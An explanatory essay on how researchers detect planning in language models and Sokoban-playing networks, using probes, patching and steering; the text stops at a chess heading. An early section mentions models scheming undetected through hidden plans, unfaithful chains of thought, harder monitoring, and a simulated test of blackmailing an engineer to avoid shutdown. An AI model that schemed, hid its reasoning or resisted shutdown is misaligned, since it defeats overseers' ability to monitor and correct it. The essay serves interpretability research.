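# Reading the intermediate computations of reasoning models as plans

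## What a model computes before it answers, and what would make it a plan

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. For most of its training, the network learns to reduce the gap between the probabilities it computed and the token that actually followed. This doesn't directly train the network to prepare a word ten tokens ahead, though it might learn to do so if that improved its later predictions.

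The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a vector for every position in the text, updates it with information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, and passes the result to the next layer. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities. Attention can still use the hidden states at earlier positions when the network processes later tokens, so the network can carry forward information it has not yet written.

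Researchers often describe the contents of a hidden state in terms of directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a toy network of three neurons. If their average activity over many contexts that involve cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the line from the origin to that point is a direction, and a researcher can measure how far any new hidden state extends along it.

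*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) includes the test item "Someone who handles financial records is", for which a good continuation is "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, so the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written. The network may have already represented "accountant" when it produced "an", or it may have arrived at "an" by some other route and then produced a noun that fits. Both computations produce the same printed sentence.

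Here, a plan is a representation of future steps or outcomes that influences what the model does before they occur. The definition also applies to networks that play chess or the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Like language models, these networks have layers and hidden states, but with one hidden state per square of the board instead of one per token. A representation of where a box will end up can influence the next move, much as a language model's representation of the upcoming word "accountant" can influence it to write "an" first.

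### Hidden steps and written steps

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long intermediate text, the chain of thought, before it answers. Its intermediate steps take two forms, the hidden states inside the network and the sentences of the chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that such models "talk in words but think in numbers".

Written steps and hidden computation also differ in how long they can run. A written step goes back into the model as input, so every later token can depend on it, and a chain of thought can run for thousands of tokens. The hidden computation for any single token passes through a fixed number of layers. Some sceptics therefore doubt that hidden planning exists. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system which spends constant time on each token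 cannot do principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to hidden planning, but reply that it leaves room for simpler, heuristic planning. People also have limited planning abilities, and they still plan ahead for the words they are about to say.

The same paper uses the usual labels, calling planning explicit when the representations of the goal are part of the model's output and implicit when they are part of its hidden activations. (Hanna and Ameisen use "latent" to mean roughly the same as "implicit".) For example, a chain of thought that includes the line "the word is accountant, so the article must be an" contains an explicit plan, while a model that goes straight to "an accountant" can only have an implicit one. Written steps are usually more legible, meaning that a reader can more easily follow a step and say what it does. Their weakness is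 faithfulness, which is how far the text reflects the computation that produced the answer.

The two forms can also mix. A model may settle on an answer in its hidden states and then write a chain of thought that leads up to it, as when it rationalises a wrong answer that the prompt suggested. Maar and colleagues class this as implicit planning, treating the answer as a hidden goal and the reasoning text as the intermediate tokens that the goal shapes. A reader would see orderly steps towards a conclusion, with no sign that the model had settled on the conclusion first.

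### Why people want to read plans

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team thinks methods that inspect models' internal activations directly have become more urgent. There is growing concern that people who monitor models by reading their outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems, because more of the models' thinking is not put into words. Lindsey gives two examples. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability to solve problems without written reasoning is not by itself evidence of unwritten plans, but it does leave a monitor who reads only the text with less information.

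Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a simulated safety test of whether Claude will blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Recent Claude models sometimes write in their reasoning that the scenario looks like a test, which makes their good behaviour hard to interpret. If the suspicion can also be present without being written down, reasoning that doesn't mention it gives no assurance that it is absent.

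Planning makes this worry more serious because a plan connects what a model does now to something it will do later. Hanna and Ameisen mention that latent planning might allow a model to scheme, or pursue hidden aims, without alerting an outside monitor. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, share the concern and add that planning may be necessary for reliable reasoning over many steps, which gives anyone who wants to know what models can do a reason to look for it too.

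### Information that is present and information that the model uses

The weakest claim about a hidden state is that it contains information about a later token. Researchers check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from hidden states. A concept is a property with defined values. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban and gives the example of the number of empty targets on the board, with values from one to four. In the accountant sentence, the concept would be the coming noun. A researcher would collect many definitions of the same form, record the hidden state at "is", before the model has written the article, and train the probe to predict the noun. A linear probe multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b and turns the resulting scores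 into probabilities, softmax(Wh + b). If the probe works on definitions outside its training set, the hidden state contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) study rhyming couplets. They say there is a "planning-compatible representation" at a given position and layer if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. The term is suitably cautious, because a probe can succeed when no planning has taken place.

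A probe that names the correct noun may have done the inference itself. The prompt contains the words "financial records", and hidden states carry traces of the prompt. A flexible enough probe could learn that people who handle financial records are accountants, and would then name the noun correctly even if the network had only stored the words. Ma and Rui note a cruder variant in which a flexible probe memorises its training labels. Simple probes are less likely to do either. As a control, Bush and colleagues also train comparable probes on the raw input, in their case the board as the network receives it, and compare the scores. These probes use nothing the network has computed, so only the margin above their scores is evidence about the network's computation.

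Hidden states may also predict future tokens by accident. Hanna and Ameisen give the examples of a model that repeats a single token forever and one that counts up from zero in twos. A probe could probably read many future tokens from either model's hidden states, though neither model needs to plan. The accountant sentence is a less artificial example. After the network processes "financial records", its hidden states will contain a good deal of information about finance just from reading the sentence so far, and that information predicts "accountant". Ma and Rui describe the same problem in verse. The position at the end of the first line may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so accumulate information about the rhyme, even if no later computation uses it. A network may also store information for use at later tokens, but a probe's accuracy alone does not distinguish this from a by-product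 of predicting the next token.

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it. Ma and Rui use the stricter term "causally active planning site" for positions and layers that pass an activation patching test. In this test, the researcher runs the model on a second prompt that leads to a different rhyme, copies one hidden state from that run into the first run at the same position and layer, and lets the first run continue. If the poem now tends to end on the second prompt's rhyme, the model was using what that hidden state contained.

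In such a test, a shift towards one particular outcome is much stronger evidence than a disturbance of the original one, as the accountant sentence shows. Hanna and Ameisen pair it with "Someone who studies living organisms is", which leads to "a biologist". Suppose a researcher copies the hidden state at "is" from the biologist sentence into the accountant sentence, and the article changes from "an" to "a". That change alone is weak evidence, because the hidden state at the last position feeds into the scores for the next token and may have carried only a preference for "a". The noun is more informative. If the model goes on to write "a bookkeeper", the copied state supplied the article but not the noun. If it writes "a biologist" in a sentence about financial records, the copied state must have carried something close to the noun itself.

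### The planned word and the words before it

A hidden state could pass the patching test and still fall short of a plan, because Ma and Rui's definition places no requirement on the words between that state and the later word it affects. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it processes "Texas", and ablating that representation (removing it, usually by setting it to zero) may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But "is" would follow "The capital of Texas" whichever city came next, so the representation affects only the last word.

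They therefore set two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept t that

1. causes it to output t at some position n + k, where k is greater than 1, and
2. causes it to output a context that licenses t.

The first condition is their definition of forward planning, and the second is their definition of backward planning. In the accountant sentence, t is "accountant", k is 2, and the licensing context is the single word "an". If a researcher ablates the representation of "accountant" at the position of "is", a model that had planned should lose its preference for "an". The Texas sentence meets the first condition and very probably fails the second.

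Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define them differently, which matters when comparing studies. They define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of goal tokens at later positions. Backward planning is using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They require a causal link from the representation to the goal only for successful planning, in which the representations help to bring about the goal tokens and the intermediate tokens make the goal tokens more likely. Maar and colleagues could thus count a representation of "accountant" that never affected the noun as forward planning, though not as successful planning, while Hanna and Ameisen would not call it forward planning. The two accounts agree when the representation does help to produce the goal. In a parallel example from Maar and colleagues, a model represents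 "elephant" at the end of a question and writes "an" before naming it. In the accountant sentence, "an" makes "accountant" more likely by ruling out "bookkeeper".

One can still object that the model follows a heuristic, a learned rule that maps the present situation to a good action without representing what comes after. Bush and colleagues face this objection with their Sokoban network, which behaves as if it plans but might only have learned many such rules. In English text "a" is much more common than "an", so a model that wrote "a" before every noun would usually be right without representing any noun. Correct use of "an" is therefore stronger evidence of planning, but a heuristic could still explain it, since the network could have learned that "an" tends to come next after talk of financial records, without representing the noun. Ablation can distinguish these explanations, because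 if such a rule produces "an", the model should still write it after its representation of "accountant" is removed.

Hanna and Ameisen consider two subtler alternative explanations. One is that the direction representing "accountant" happens to lie close to the direction that raises the score of "an". Changing the first direction would then change the article even though the network took no step from noun to article. They test this by altering the "accountant" representation while holding the model's other features fixed, which leaves only its direct effect on the output. They then compare the result with what happens when everything downstream is free to respond.

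The other rival explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, in which case writing "an" would take no more planning than writing a first syllable. They reply with a different example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which continues with "is 1". The verb has to agree with a number that comes after it, and a verb and the phrase that follows it are hard to regard as one word. This supports the view that models can plan over such distances, but it leaves open how a given network handles "an accountant", unless the two tasks share a mechanism.

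### A test by suppression

Nainani and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for judging whether a model planned a particular token in a particular text. They contrast planning with improvisation, in which the model selects a word only when it reaches that word's position. They analyze sparse features, which are directions in hidden states that an auxiliary network has found. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that can be named, such as accountancy.

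Their first criterion, future-token encoding, concerns what a feature stands for. The researcher multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as if it were a finished hidden state, and lists the K tokens whose scores it would raise most. If a word that the model writes later is on the list, the feature encodes that word. Precursor influence, their other criterion, concerns what the feature does. The researcher subtracts a multiple α of the feature's direction from the hidden state at an early position and lets the model write the text again. Three changes must follow:

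- the next token changes,
- at least one token between the next token and the future word changes,
- the future word disappears from the text.

A feature that meets both criteria is a planning feature. A feature that encodes the future word but affects it only at the position just before the word appears is a sign of improvisation. Many features encode no future word and do other jobs, such as keeping the syntax correct, and the procedure classifies them as neither.

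Nainani and colleagues also withhold judgment when the future word already appears in the prompt, because a feature that encodes the word may reflect attention to that earlier occurrence. If the prompt had begun "My sister is an accountant", for instance, the test could not distinguish a plan to write "accountant" from attention to the word in the prompt. They do the same when the suppression produces nonsense. This exclusion is essential because the definition requires only that some positive α have the specified effects, and a large enough α will ruin any text, removing the future word along with everything else.

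In the accountant sentence, the next token is "an" and the future word is "accountant", with no token between them. Hanna and Ameisen use this sentence as a simple case of planning, but it fails this test, which, read literally, requires an intermediate token to change. The exclusion follows from an assumption that Nainani and colleagues state openly, that planning for a future token affects the tokens in between. Their demand for distance is also useful in practice. If suppression flips "an" to "a", for whatever reason, "accountant" will probably disappear because it no longer fits the grammar, so over such a short span the loss of the word adds little evidence beyond the change of article.

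A researcher also can't lengthen the English example by adding an adjective, because in "an extremely careful accountant" the article agrees with "extremely", not the noun. Spanish would work better, since its articles and many of its adjectives agree with the gender of the noun even at a distance. Hanna and Ameisen have a Spanish item whose answer is "el pulpo" (the octopus). If a model about to write "el pequeño pulpo" (the small octopus) switched to "medusa" (jellyfish), it would have to write "la pequeña medusa", changing both the article and the form of the adjective. Verse allows an even longer gap, since a whole line can lead up to the rhyme, which is why most of the work on planned words uses couplets.

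### Weighing a plan by its consequences

Bush and colleagues approach the question from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a network learns by acting and receiving rewards. Planning in this field usually means decision-time planning, in which a program chooses its immediate action by predicting and evaluating the consequences of future actions. Researchers traditionally ascribe it to programs with an explicit model of their environment. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search over such a model to find the action with the best long-run result. The network that Bush and colleagues study is model-free, meaning it has no explicit model, so they relax the definition to allow any way of predicting consequences. They define a plan as a sequence of potential future actions, and they say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,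 and is influenced by them when it acts.

The middle requirement, evaluation, has no counterpart in the criteria for language models. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Suppose a network represented a route for a box and followed it regardless of where it led. Its representation of the future would influence the present, but Bush and colleagues would still not say that it plans. As evidence of evaluation, they look for cases in which the network avoids or improves a bad plan. Their procedure follows the order of the definition. They probe for concepts that could make up a plan, then watch how the plan forms and changes, and then intervene on it to see whether the moves change.

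In the accountant example, "an" followed by "accountant" is a sequence of only two future actions. Ablation can show whether the model's representation of "accountant" influences its choice of article. But the sentence doesn't require the model to evaluate anything. The model may retrieve "accountant" from the description, as one recalls a fact, and fit the article to it without assessing the noun or considering another.

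The task would involve evaluation if the instructions forbade the letter c, which would rule out "accountant" but allow "auditor" and "bookkeeper". A model that plans in the sense of Bush and colleagues might represent "accountant", predict that the word will break the rule, and replace it with another noun before writing the article. A researcher would check whether "accountant" appears in the hidden states at "is" and is replaced by "bookkeeper" in higher layers. They would also need an intervention to test whether the rule caused the change, because the network could represent both nouns from the start and one could fade for unrelated reasons.

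Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, but their two conditions take the goal as given and require only that the words leading to it adapt. Bush and colleagues also require the model to evaluate its plan. Someone monitoring a model for hidden aims would want to know both what it is working toward and whether it has compared that course with others.

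### Where the criteria differ

The criteria differ in how far ahead the representation must reach (its planning horizon), how specific it must be, whether the model must consider alternatives, and whether the model is expected to keep to its plan or allowed to revise it.

| Criterion | Horizon | Specificity | Alternatives | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | No fixed limit within the game | A sequence of actions | Must evaluate plans, which may mean rejecting some | Revision allowed, and useful as evidence |
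| Hanna and Ameisen | At least two tokens | A particular token or concept | No requirement | One representation must shape the context and produce the word |
| Maar and colleagues | Any later position | Properties of the goal, such as its rhyme | No requirement | Intermediate tokens must lead towards the goal |
| Nainani and colleagues | At least one token between the next token and the planned one | A particular token | No requirement | Early suppression must remove the planned word |
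| Ma and Rui | Set by the couplet | A rhyme word or rhyme sound | No requirement | No requirement |

The criteria differ on horizon mostly by convention, and counting tokens makes it easy to translate between them. Their differences on specificity are harder to reconcile. Suppose that at "is" the network represents only "a noun that begins with a vowel sound", and selects "accountant" one token later. This representation would explain why the model writes "an". Maar and colleagues could accept it as a plan because it encodes a property of the goal token, and Hanna and Ameisen might accept it as a planned concept. Nainani and colleagues would accept it only if "accountant" itself ranked among the K tokens that the feature promotes, and a broad feature may well favour other words. The same problem arises in verse when a model prepares a rhyme sound but chooses the word later. A report that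 a model does not plan may therefore mean only that its plans are too vague to meet the criterion used.

Consistency is also ambiguous between storing a plan and rebuilding it. A model might form "accountant" once, at "is", and use that hidden state until it produces the noun. Or it might work out the noun afresh at every position from the words "financial records", which remain available throughout. In the second case, the noun may well return after a researcher suppresses it at "is". Tests that intervene at a single position will then tend to find no plan, even though the model did represent the noun at "is" and that representation may have influenced the article. None of the criteria for language models explicitly covers a plan that the model keeps rebuilding.

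All of them primarily concern hidden states, but the distinction between information that is present and information that the model uses also applies to the chain of thought. If a reasoning model writes "the word is accountant" before it answers, we can read the plan without a probe, but we still don't know whether the answer depended on that line. We can again test this by intervening, here by replacing "accountant" with "bookkeeper", letting the model continue, and checking whether the answer begins with "a" instead of "an".

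## Reading a plan with probes in networks that play Sokoban

In the version of Sokoban that researchers usually give to neural networks, a player moves around an 8×8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. When the player walks into a box, it moves one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks the way. The player can't pull, so a box that reaches a corner stays there. A player that always pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target will sometimes block the only way to the remaining boxes.

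Sokoban is convenient for reading plans because every step of a solution happens at a particular place. A researcher can probe what the network represents about each of the 64 squares and draw the results on the board.

### A network with no model of the game

Bush and colleagues study a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its input represents each square of the board as one of seven symbols, such as a wall, a box or a box on a target. Each of its three layers keeps a hidden state of 32 numbers for every square. A layer updates these numbers by convolution. It computes a square's new hidden state from the current hidden states of that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small table of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. The layers are recurrent, meaning they keep their hidden states from one move to the next,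 so the network can continue a computation it began several moves earlier.

Before each move, the stack of three layers runs three times on the same board, and each run is called a tick. This gives nine rounds of computation per move. In each round, a kernel can carry information only one square, though a separate connection gives every square a summary of the whole grid. After the third tick, the network outputs a score for each possible move and an estimate of future reward.

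No part of this network is designed to predict the next board. In training it gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 point whenever a box reached a target, and it lost 1 point whenever a box left a target and 0.01 points for every step. After 250 million steps it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before. It solved more of the difficult levels when Bush and colleagues held the player still for a few steps at the start, as Guez and colleagues had already found with earlier DRCs. Planning would explain this, but elaborate heuristics might too.

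### Labelling a board by hand

Bush and colleagues start by choosing concepts that a plan could consist of. What happens to a Sokoban square depends on its immediate neighbours, and the network has a separate hidden state for each square, so they look for concepts that belong to single squares. They choose two, each with the values UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. "Agent approach direction" records whether the player will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will do so next. "Box push direction" records whether the player will push a box off the square and in which direction the next such push will go. (The paper is inconsistent on whether LEFT means that the player comes from the left or moves left. Its arrows show the direction of movement, and the labels below follow them.)

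Neither value is visible on the board. The researchers let the network play an episode to the end, then label every square at every step according to what happened afterwards.

Take a 3×3 room with no inner walls. The player stands at the top centre, a box is in the middle, and the target is at the bottom right. Suppose the network solves this in four moves. The player goes down, which pushes the box to the bottom centre, then left, down, and right, which pushes the box onto the target. In the starting position, the squares get these labels, with the player's label first and the box's second:

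| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | NEVER / NEVER | NEVER / NEVER (player) | NEVER / NEVER |
| Middle | LEFT / NEVER | DOWN / DOWN (box) | NEVER / NEVER |
| Bottom | DOWN / NEVER | RIGHT / RIGHT | NEVER / NEVER (target) |

The target's box label is NEVER because the box arrives there and doesn't leave. The player's starting square is labeled NEVER because the player doesn't come back to it. After the first move, both labels of the middle square change to NEVER, since the step onto it and the push off it have already happened.

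The same position has a longer solution. The player could walk around to the left of the box, push it right, walk around to the square above it and push it down. The box labels would then be RIGHT for the middle square and DOWN for the square to its right. Since the labels depend on which solution the network later chooses, a probe can't predict them all correctly from the rules of the game alone.

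### The probe and the raw-board comparison

For the square at (x, y), the linear probe takes the hidden state g(x, y) from one layer and uses a vector w_k to compute a score for each of the five classes k:

l_k = w_k · g(x, y)

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as before. The probe has 160 weights (five vectors of 32 numbers) and uses the same ones on every square. Bush and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and concept on 3,000 episodes, and test them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. They also train larger probes, with 1,440 weights, that read the hidden states in the 3×3 patch around the square. For comparison, they train both kinds of probe on the raw board instead of the hidden states.

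Accuracy would be a misleading score for these probes, because the player never enters most squares again and pushes boxes off even fewer. In the small room above, a probe that always answered NEVER would be right about the box on seven of the nine squares. In the experiment, the one-square probe on the raw board came close to doing this. It correctly labelled 99.8% of the squares where no further push would occur, and its NEVER answers were correct 93% of the time, but it never identified a push up, down or left.

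Class-by-class scores expose this fault. Precision P is the share of a probe's answers for a class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and the macro F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so the rare directions count as much as NEVER. Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives the following macro F1 values:

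| Concept and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Player, 3×3 patch | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box, 3×3 patch | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

### Probes that do too much, and concepts that fit too well

The table shows the start of a problem mentioned earlier, in which the probe does the inference itself. The probe on the raw board doubles its score when it is also given the neighbouring squares. The probes on hidden states improve much less, which suggests that the network has already gathered most of the relevant information at each square. Bush and colleagues found the same pattern with patches of up to 7×7 squares.

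The raw-board probe is still a rather easy opponent. It sees one symbol, or nine, whereas a hidden state may contain traces of the whole board simply because convolutions mix neighbouring squares. An untrained network of the same shape would mix them too, so probing one would be a stricter control. The nearest thing in the paper is a series of probes on 50 snapshots of the network, taken every million steps early in its training. Their scores rose steeply over this period, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the final result. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the labels depend on how the network plays, and that changed as well.)

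The choice of concepts is harder to check. Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that would be useful for planning and found both, but the probes might have detected something simpler that correlates with them. The network might represent only which squares the player will visit and which squares boxes will leave, without any directions. Probes for these yes-or-no concepts had a much easier task but scored only slightly better than the probes for directions. If the network had no information about direction, the gap should have been large. They also swapped the concepts around, probing for the direction in which the player leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. One-square probes did moderately worse on the first and slightly worse on the second.

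They also tested the rival idea that the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. They trained probes on the hidden states of the entire board to predict the player's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the one-square probes, but they did only slightly better than equivalent probes trained on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to represent what will happen on each square, without explicitly representing when. This is the most convincing of the controls on concepts because its result could have supported the rival idea.

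### From arrows to a route

A probe classifies each square separately and is not trained to make its answers fit together. When Bush and colleagues drew the answers for a whole board as arrows, however, the arrows tended to form connected paths. Box arrows led from particular boxes to particular targets, and player arrows traced the walks in between. The decoded plan often covered the complete solution very early in the episode. Its errors were mostly a few wrong arrows in the player's walk, and later steps almost always corrected them.

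To see how a plan develops, the researchers held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks on an unchanging board. The macro F1 of the layer 3 probes rose over these ticks for both concepts, so the decoded arrows came closer to what the player eventually did.

A rising score shows that the network is settling on a route, which might be a bad one. A test with corridors is more informative. Each level has a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, a second target on the entrance square, and a second box right next to that square. The tempting first move pushes the near box onto the near target and seals the corridor. If the network plans backwards from the far end, longer corridors should require more time, and they did. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, two for length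 10, and three for length 14. In the decoded plans for the longest corridors, the player's path grew backwards from the far box. Once it reached the entrance, the arrows changed so that the player would push the near box out of the way.

Other decoded plans also grew forwards from boxes, and the forward and backward pieces often met between box and target. Several routes could lengthen during the same tick. Bush and colleagues therefore describe this as a parallel search in both directions. It differs from MuZero's tree search, which works forwards from the current position, but it suits an architecture that updates every square at once.

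Their evidence for evaluation, the middle part of their criterion for planning, comes from similar pictures. In one level, the first decoded route pushes a box through a corridor, which would trap the player on the wrong side, and a longer route replaces it within a few ticks. In others, the network first routes two boxes to the same target, then redirects one. When the researchers added a wall across a decoded route, the network formed a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it switched to the shorter route in three of the five examples and kept the old one in the other two. These hand-picked episodes on handmade levels are consistent with a search that checks its routes, but they don't show how often the network does this.

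### Making the network take the long way round

To test whether the arrows matter for behaviour, Bush and colleagues steer the network with the probe's own vectors. Adding w_k to the hidden state of a square,

g'(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k,

raises the probe's score for class k there. If the network uses the same direction in its hidden states to represent its plan, the player should act accordingly.

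They designed 25 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and turned each into eight versions by rotation and reflection, for 200 in total. Another 200 levels offer a short and a long route for one of the boxes. Without interference, the network takes the short option in both types. The intervention adds the NEVER vector to every square of the short route at every step. It also adds one direction vector at the start of the long route, until the player or the box has made that first move. A trial counts as a success only if the network then solves the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers repeated everything with random vectors of similar length. The success rates, in percent, were:

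| Layer | Player's path, probe vectors | Player's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The 80.6% for boxes at layer 3 may be better evidence than the 98.8% for the player's path. Random vectors diverted the player in about 30% of trials, though the rate varied widely from one vector to another (the standard deviations exceed 30 points). Disturbing the short path in almost any way is therefore sometimes enough to divert the player, whereas random vectors at layer 3 almost never sent the box along the long route.

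Most of the intervention consists of blocking the short route, so the network might merely be avoiding the marked squares. When Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors, success fell for both types of level, and much more for the player's path than for the box routes. The direction vectors for boxes therefore have some effect without the blocking, while the near-perfect result for the player depends heavily on it.

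They also used steering to improve the network's play. On another 200 corridor levels, the network solved none without extra time. Adding a direction vector at the corridor entrance, the near box or both let it solve levels it otherwise failed, as did extra time. The effect depended on the layer. At layer 2, steering the player's path worked well, but steering the box did no better than random vectors.

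Probes and interventions also worked on two other versions of the DRC, one with a single layer and nine ticks and one with nine layers and a single tick, and on a ResNet, a feedforward network that has no memory between moves. In the ResNet, the box probes were most accurate around layer 10 and the player probes around layer 16, so the network may compute where the boxes should go before it computes how the player will get there.

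### Harder levels and a restless player

At about the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC of the same size and probed it. They call a plan causally represented if a simple model can extract it from the hidden states and if changing those states changes the plan accordingly. Their probes read all three layers at once and were trained on the hardest set of levels. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy, a long horizon given that episodes last at most 120 steps.

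They objected that Bush and colleagues had worked with toy levels, most of which don't require long-term planning. The criticism applies to the interventions, since Bush and colleagues scored their main probes on ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues instead intervened at ordinary moments in hard levels, and with a more careful edit. For a probe vector p and a hidden state h, they set

h' = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

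which moves h just far enough along p for the score of the chosen class to reach α, and leaves it alone if the score is already that high. They also set the scores of the other classes to zero.

With the box probe, this edit changed the player's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits meant to make the player push a box somewhere it could not be recovered from, which the network tended not to do. When the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the other three directions worked without such a dead end, the success rate was 82.5%. With the probe for the player's direction, the rate was only 7.1%, or 20.7% on the more generous count.

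This result is compatible with the 98.8% above because the tests differed. Bush and colleagues blocked an entire path, at every step, in levels where the player first had to walk to the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square, often while the player was pushing a box and the plan for the box presumably determined the move. The network usually returned to a better route as soon as they stopped editing. A DRC can recompute its plan from the board at every tick, which can counteract a single edit.

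They also noticed that the player sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. During these cycles, the decoded plan changed 60% faster than at other times. This "pacing" seems to give the network extra ticks to improve the plan. To test this, they trained a network that could also choose to stand still, at a lower penalty than moving. It replaced some of its circling with standing still, and the total time it spent in cycles remained the same, as one would expect if the network needed the time regardless of how the player spent it. Pacing may also explain why it helps to hold the player in place at the start. Doing so for six steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the network solved only with these extra steps, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

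They were more sceptical than Bush and colleagues that the network performs search. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

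### From decoded arrows to the weights

A probe can show that a route exists in the hidden states, but not how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of the DRC used in the 2024 study. Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across all squares. Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 mark future moves directly, so researchers can read them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, the active squares are those from which the player will push a box to the right.

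To check that these path channels store the plan, the researchers erased the values that channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The difference isn't due to the number of channels, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

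Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover ten to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because the long-term channel can hold the second push until the first is over. The labels that Bush and colleagues used record only the next push from each square, so their arrows could not have shown the second push.

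Routes grow through the kernels that connect path channels. Suppose a row has six squares, with the player on square 1, a box on square 2 and the target on square 6. The input activates "box right" at square 2 and at square 5, from which a push to the right would put the box on the target. One part of the kernel then extends the activity forwards from 2 to 3, and another extends it backwards from 5 to 4, which completes the route. Other kernels produce turns by passing the activity to a channel for a different direction, but their weights are smaller, so routes go straight until something stops them. This idealised picture matches the search from both ends that Bush and colleagues had inferred from decoded plans.

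Walls contribute negative values. When a growing route hits a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase the last few squares, so another route can grow. In one large level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at a dead end positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. Over 512 levels, the same change prevented a neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. If two routes for the same box remain, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other at the box's square until only one is active. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. The 2024 study had found no such competition between simultaneous plans.

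Researchers can also check the probes by editing the channels directly. Editing the box channels produced the intended change of action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the player's movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had captured "a predictive, not causal representation", because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The gap for the player's direction is wide enough to support this, but the gap for boxes is only a few points, so the box probe seems to have captured nearly the right representation.

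Taufeeque and colleagues found the same types of channels and kernels in four more DRCs that they trained independently. But 21 of the 96 channels in the original network have no clear meaning, and the researchers can't yet explain when the player leaves one box for another.

One test suggests how this network evaluates routes. The researchers started it with two partly built routes for the same box, one of 13 squares and one of seven, each two squares short of completion. It chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter. The network thus seems to favour whichever route connects first with the stronger activity, and it has no separate measure of length, even though training penalised every step. Short routes usually win because they take fewer ticks to build. This process can discard routes that run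 into walls and choose between those that remain, which arguably meets the requirement that a planner evaluate its plans. But it is much cruder than adding up the expected reward of each route.

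## Testing whether a chess network uses the moves it foresees

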